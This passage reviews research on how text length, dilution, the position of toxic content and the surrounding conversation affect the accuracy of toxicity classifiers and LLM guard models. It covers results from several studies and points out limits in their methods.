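
Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested whether Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards, can find toxic sentences in long inputs. Each test had four steps:

1. Draw random toxic and clean sentences from one dataset (Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, OLID or Implicit Hate) to fill 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens. Toxic sentences make up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the input.
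2. Put the toxic sentences in the first, middle or last third of the input, or spread them throughout.
3. Number the sentences and ask the model to list the numbers of the toxic ones.
4. Repeat this 128 times with different random draws, and pool the answers.

A sentence averages about 30 tokens, so the inputs contain roughly 20 to 200 sentences.

Recall fell as the inputs got longer, and it stayed below the models' recall when they were given the same sentences one at a time. Ghorbanpour and Fraser graph recall by length but don't give exact figures. They also tested Qwen-2.5 and Mistral on inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, which are too long for Llama-3, and found the same patterns.

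Both precision and recall improved as the share of toxic sentences rose. Some of the gain in precision was expected, because precision rises with prevalence even when a model's error rates stay the same. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, so the models recognised a larger fraction of toxic sentences when there were more of them. Macro-F1 was highest when about a quarter of the input was toxic. It levelled off or fell when half was toxic, because the models wrongly flagged more of the clean sentences.

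In long lists of sentences, the models flagged roughly the right number, but often the wrong ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. So when toxicity was rare (5% or 10% of sentences), macro-F1 on OLID and Implicit Hate was slightly higher for lists than for single sentences.

To study dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of toxic sentences fixed and added clean ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. But adding clean sentences also makes the input longer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length.

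In inputs of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them toxic, the models found toxic sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. But on the Wikipedia comments and OLID, Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest this is because Mistral's attention covers a sliding window of tokens, which gives tokens in the middle denser coverage.

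Explicit abuse was easier to find than implicit abuse in these inputs, but the same difference appears when the models judged one sentence at a time, without surrounding text. The table gives their recall on single sentences, in percent, first for explicit abuse and then for implicit abuse.

| Dataset | Llama-3 | Qwen-2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Wikipedia comments | 99 / 97 | 98 / 88 | 99 / 95 |
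| OLID | 94 / 81 | 87 / 59 | 90 / 72 |
| Implicit Hate | 96 / 88 | 89 / 69 | 98 / 89 |

The inputs are lists of unrelated sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that this may make the task easier than it would be with real documents, because the models don't have to follow a narrative. The clean sentences may make it harder, because they come from the same datasets as the toxic ones. In the Implicit Hate tests, they are mostly other tweets from hate groups, which are easier to mistake for abuse than ordinary prose.

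The task also requires more than most moderation systems need. For a 6,000-token input that is half toxic, the correct answer is a list of about 100 numbers, and a model may lose track while writing it. A moderator who only wants to know whether a text contains any abuse needs the model to find just one toxic sentence. If the model has an independent 40% chance of finding each toxic sentence, it will find at least one in 99% of texts that contain ten, but in only 40% of texts that contain one.

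A test set in *AprielGuard* (2025) uses more realistic inputs, such as conversations, incident summaries and operational reports. But its developers also inserted the violations themselves, at various depths in the text.

### Is it dilution or length?

*LongGuard* separates the effects of length and dilution by comparing two kinds of long input. One surrounds an unsafe passage with harmless text, and the other repeats the unsafe passage. Recall was higher with repetition, by a margin that grew from 9 to 42 points, so dilution explains most of the loss. Even with repetition, recall fell somewhat, so length also has an effect of its own, perhaps because the models handle distant positions in a long input poorly.

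The unsafe share of the input has a large effect on recall:

| Share of words in the unsafe passage | Recall, prompts | Recall, answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 74% | 84% |
| Under 0.5% | 32% | 34% |

False alarms hardly increased with length, as the share of safe inputs that the guard models classified correctly fell by an average of only 1.3 points between the shortest and longest inputs. This drop came mainly from four models that often failed to give a valid verdict on the longest inputs, which *LongGuard* counts as a false alarm when the text is safe. A guard model that judges a whole input therefore becomes more lenient as the input grows, while taking the maximum over pieces makes a detector stricter.

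In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether Perspective gives texts lower toxicity scores simply because they are long. They gave GPT-4 twenty prompts that asked for insults. The answers averaged 20 words and scored 0.478 on average. When the prompts asked for about 500 words, the average score fell to 0.382. The researchers then repeated each short answer 25 times, and the repeated answers scored slightly higher than the originals. The lower scores of the real long answers therefore probably come from their content, such as more harmless words around each insult.

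This result agrees with *LongGuard*, but the test may have been weaker than it looks. If Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, it processed only about four or five of the 25 copies.

### Very short texts

Short texts may not contain enough information for a detector to judge them reliably. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* raises this objection to the common practice of scoring 20-token samples of a model's output. Cutting a sample at a fixed number of tokens can also split its last word and leave an offensive one, as when "assess" becomes "ass".

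The researchers repeated their evaluation with samples of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end of each sample. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5. The filtered model's training data excluded documents with a score above 0.05.

| Model | Prompts | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
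| Trained on all of C4 | toxic | 87% | 86% |
| Trained on all of C4 | non-toxic | 44% | 37% |
| Trained on filtered C4 | toxic | 41% | 24% |
| Trained on filtered C4 | non-toxic | 17% | 4% |

Longer continuations give a model more opportunities to write something toxic, yet the rate fell in all four rows. The short samples may have caused many false alarms, or the extra text may have diluted the toxicity in the longer ones. The experiment changed both the length and the endings, so its results can't separate these explanations.

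Human ratings give some support to the first explanation. For continuations of toxic prompts, Perspective's scores agreed less well with people's judgements when the text had fewer than 50 words, while for non-toxic prompts agreement was similar at all lengths. But people rated only 300 samples from each model, a quarter of them from toxic prompts, so the comparison for toxic prompts is based on an average of about 25 texts per length band.

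### When length becomes a false cue

A detector can also learn from its training data that short texts are more likely to be toxic. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied this problem in Wikipedia comments, which tend to be shorter when they are toxic.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of short training comments are toxic but only 5% of long ones. The odds of toxicity are then 0.25 for short comments and 0.053 for long ones, a ratio of 4.75. If a detector learns this ratio, wording that would score 0.40 in a long comment scores 0.76 in a short one. This improves in-domain performance because the training data has this pattern, but it causes false alarms on a platform where almost every post is short.

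Dixon and colleagues focused mainly on false alarms on harmless sentences about identity groups. In an example from a Jigsaw presentation published by Data Council, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." a score of 0.82. Words like "gay" appeared too often in toxic comments, and the imbalance varied with comment length. The researchers added text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, and matched it by length to correct the imbalance in both short and long comments. The presentation lists 4,620 added examples, compared with 127,820 in the original dataset.

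Matching by length is important because, if all the added encyclopedia passages were long, the detector could learn that "gay" is harmless in long texts and still treat it as a sign of toxicity in short ones.

### Do earlier comments help?

Sometimes a comment's meaning depends on the comment before it. "Great argument!" is praise on its own but may be sarcastic as a reply to an insult. Giving the detector the earlier comment makes the input longer but can make the meaning clearer.

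Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, first measured how often context changes people's judgements of toxicity. Two separate groups of annotators labelled the same 250 Wikipedia comments, and one group also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine of these became toxic and four became non-toxic.

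The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 other comments, half of them with context. They tested several detectors against the labels from annotators who had context. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over five random splits.

| Detector | Comment only | With the previous comment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labels made with context | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| BERT, trained on Civil Comments | 78.1 | 81.7 |
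| Perspective | 79.3 | 81.9 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from context. However, only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context are toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments, too few to rule out a gain of three points. The detectors also received only the previous comment as context, and all the comments were under about 400 characters, so the study provides little evidence about long discussions.

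A comment's position in a thread can affect detectors in different ways. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared the labels that human raters and two Anthropic language models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to news comments. In the raters' labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. In Haiku's labels, it rose by 0.93 points per level, or 4.7 points from the original comment to the fifth level. Across the whole collection, 7.6% of comments are toxic.

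About 90% of this distortion came from false alarms, which became more common deeper in the thread. The trend also appeared within individual threads, so a few unusually hostile discussions can't explain it. Detoxify's false alarms rose by at most 0.07 points per level, while those of IMSYPP, another trained classifier, fell by 0.74 points. A study of whether online discussions become more hostile could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on its detector.

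### Real comments of different lengths

Few studies report a detector's performance by length on texts that people actually wrote. *CoGate-LSTM* does so for Wikipedia comments, with macro-F1 for BERT and for its own detector:

| Length in tokens | Comments | BERT | CoGate-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 42,215 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 50–100 | 38,900 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 100–200 | 51,234 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
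| 200–500 | 21,847 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Over 500 | 5,314 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Both detectors do best on comments of medium length, but the differences are small. Scores on the longest comments are only 0.04 below those in the best band. This drop is much smaller than the losses in the insertion tests, probably because a toxic comment often contains more than one toxic sentence and rarely runs to thousands of words.

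There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. The bands add up to 159,510 comments, almost exactly the size of Jigsaw's training set, so they may include comments that the detectors were trained on. Macro-F1 also depends on the share of comments that are toxic, which *CoGate-LSTM* doesn't give for each band. A detector with a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.04 would have a macro-F1 of 0.84 if 10% of comments were toxic and 0.79 if 5% were. That difference is as large as the range of BERT's scores in the table. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate for each band, on comments held out from training, would avoid both problems.

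Other evidence on natural texts is indirect. Züfle and colleagues found no significant link between text length and the drops in performance on their difficult test sets, but those sets contain mostly short posts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* excluded comments with fewer than 15 or more than 300 characters, citing earlier research on detectors' weaknesses on very short and very long texts. The upper limit is only slightly longer than a standard tweet, so the study's results don't cover the longer arguments that Reddit allows.
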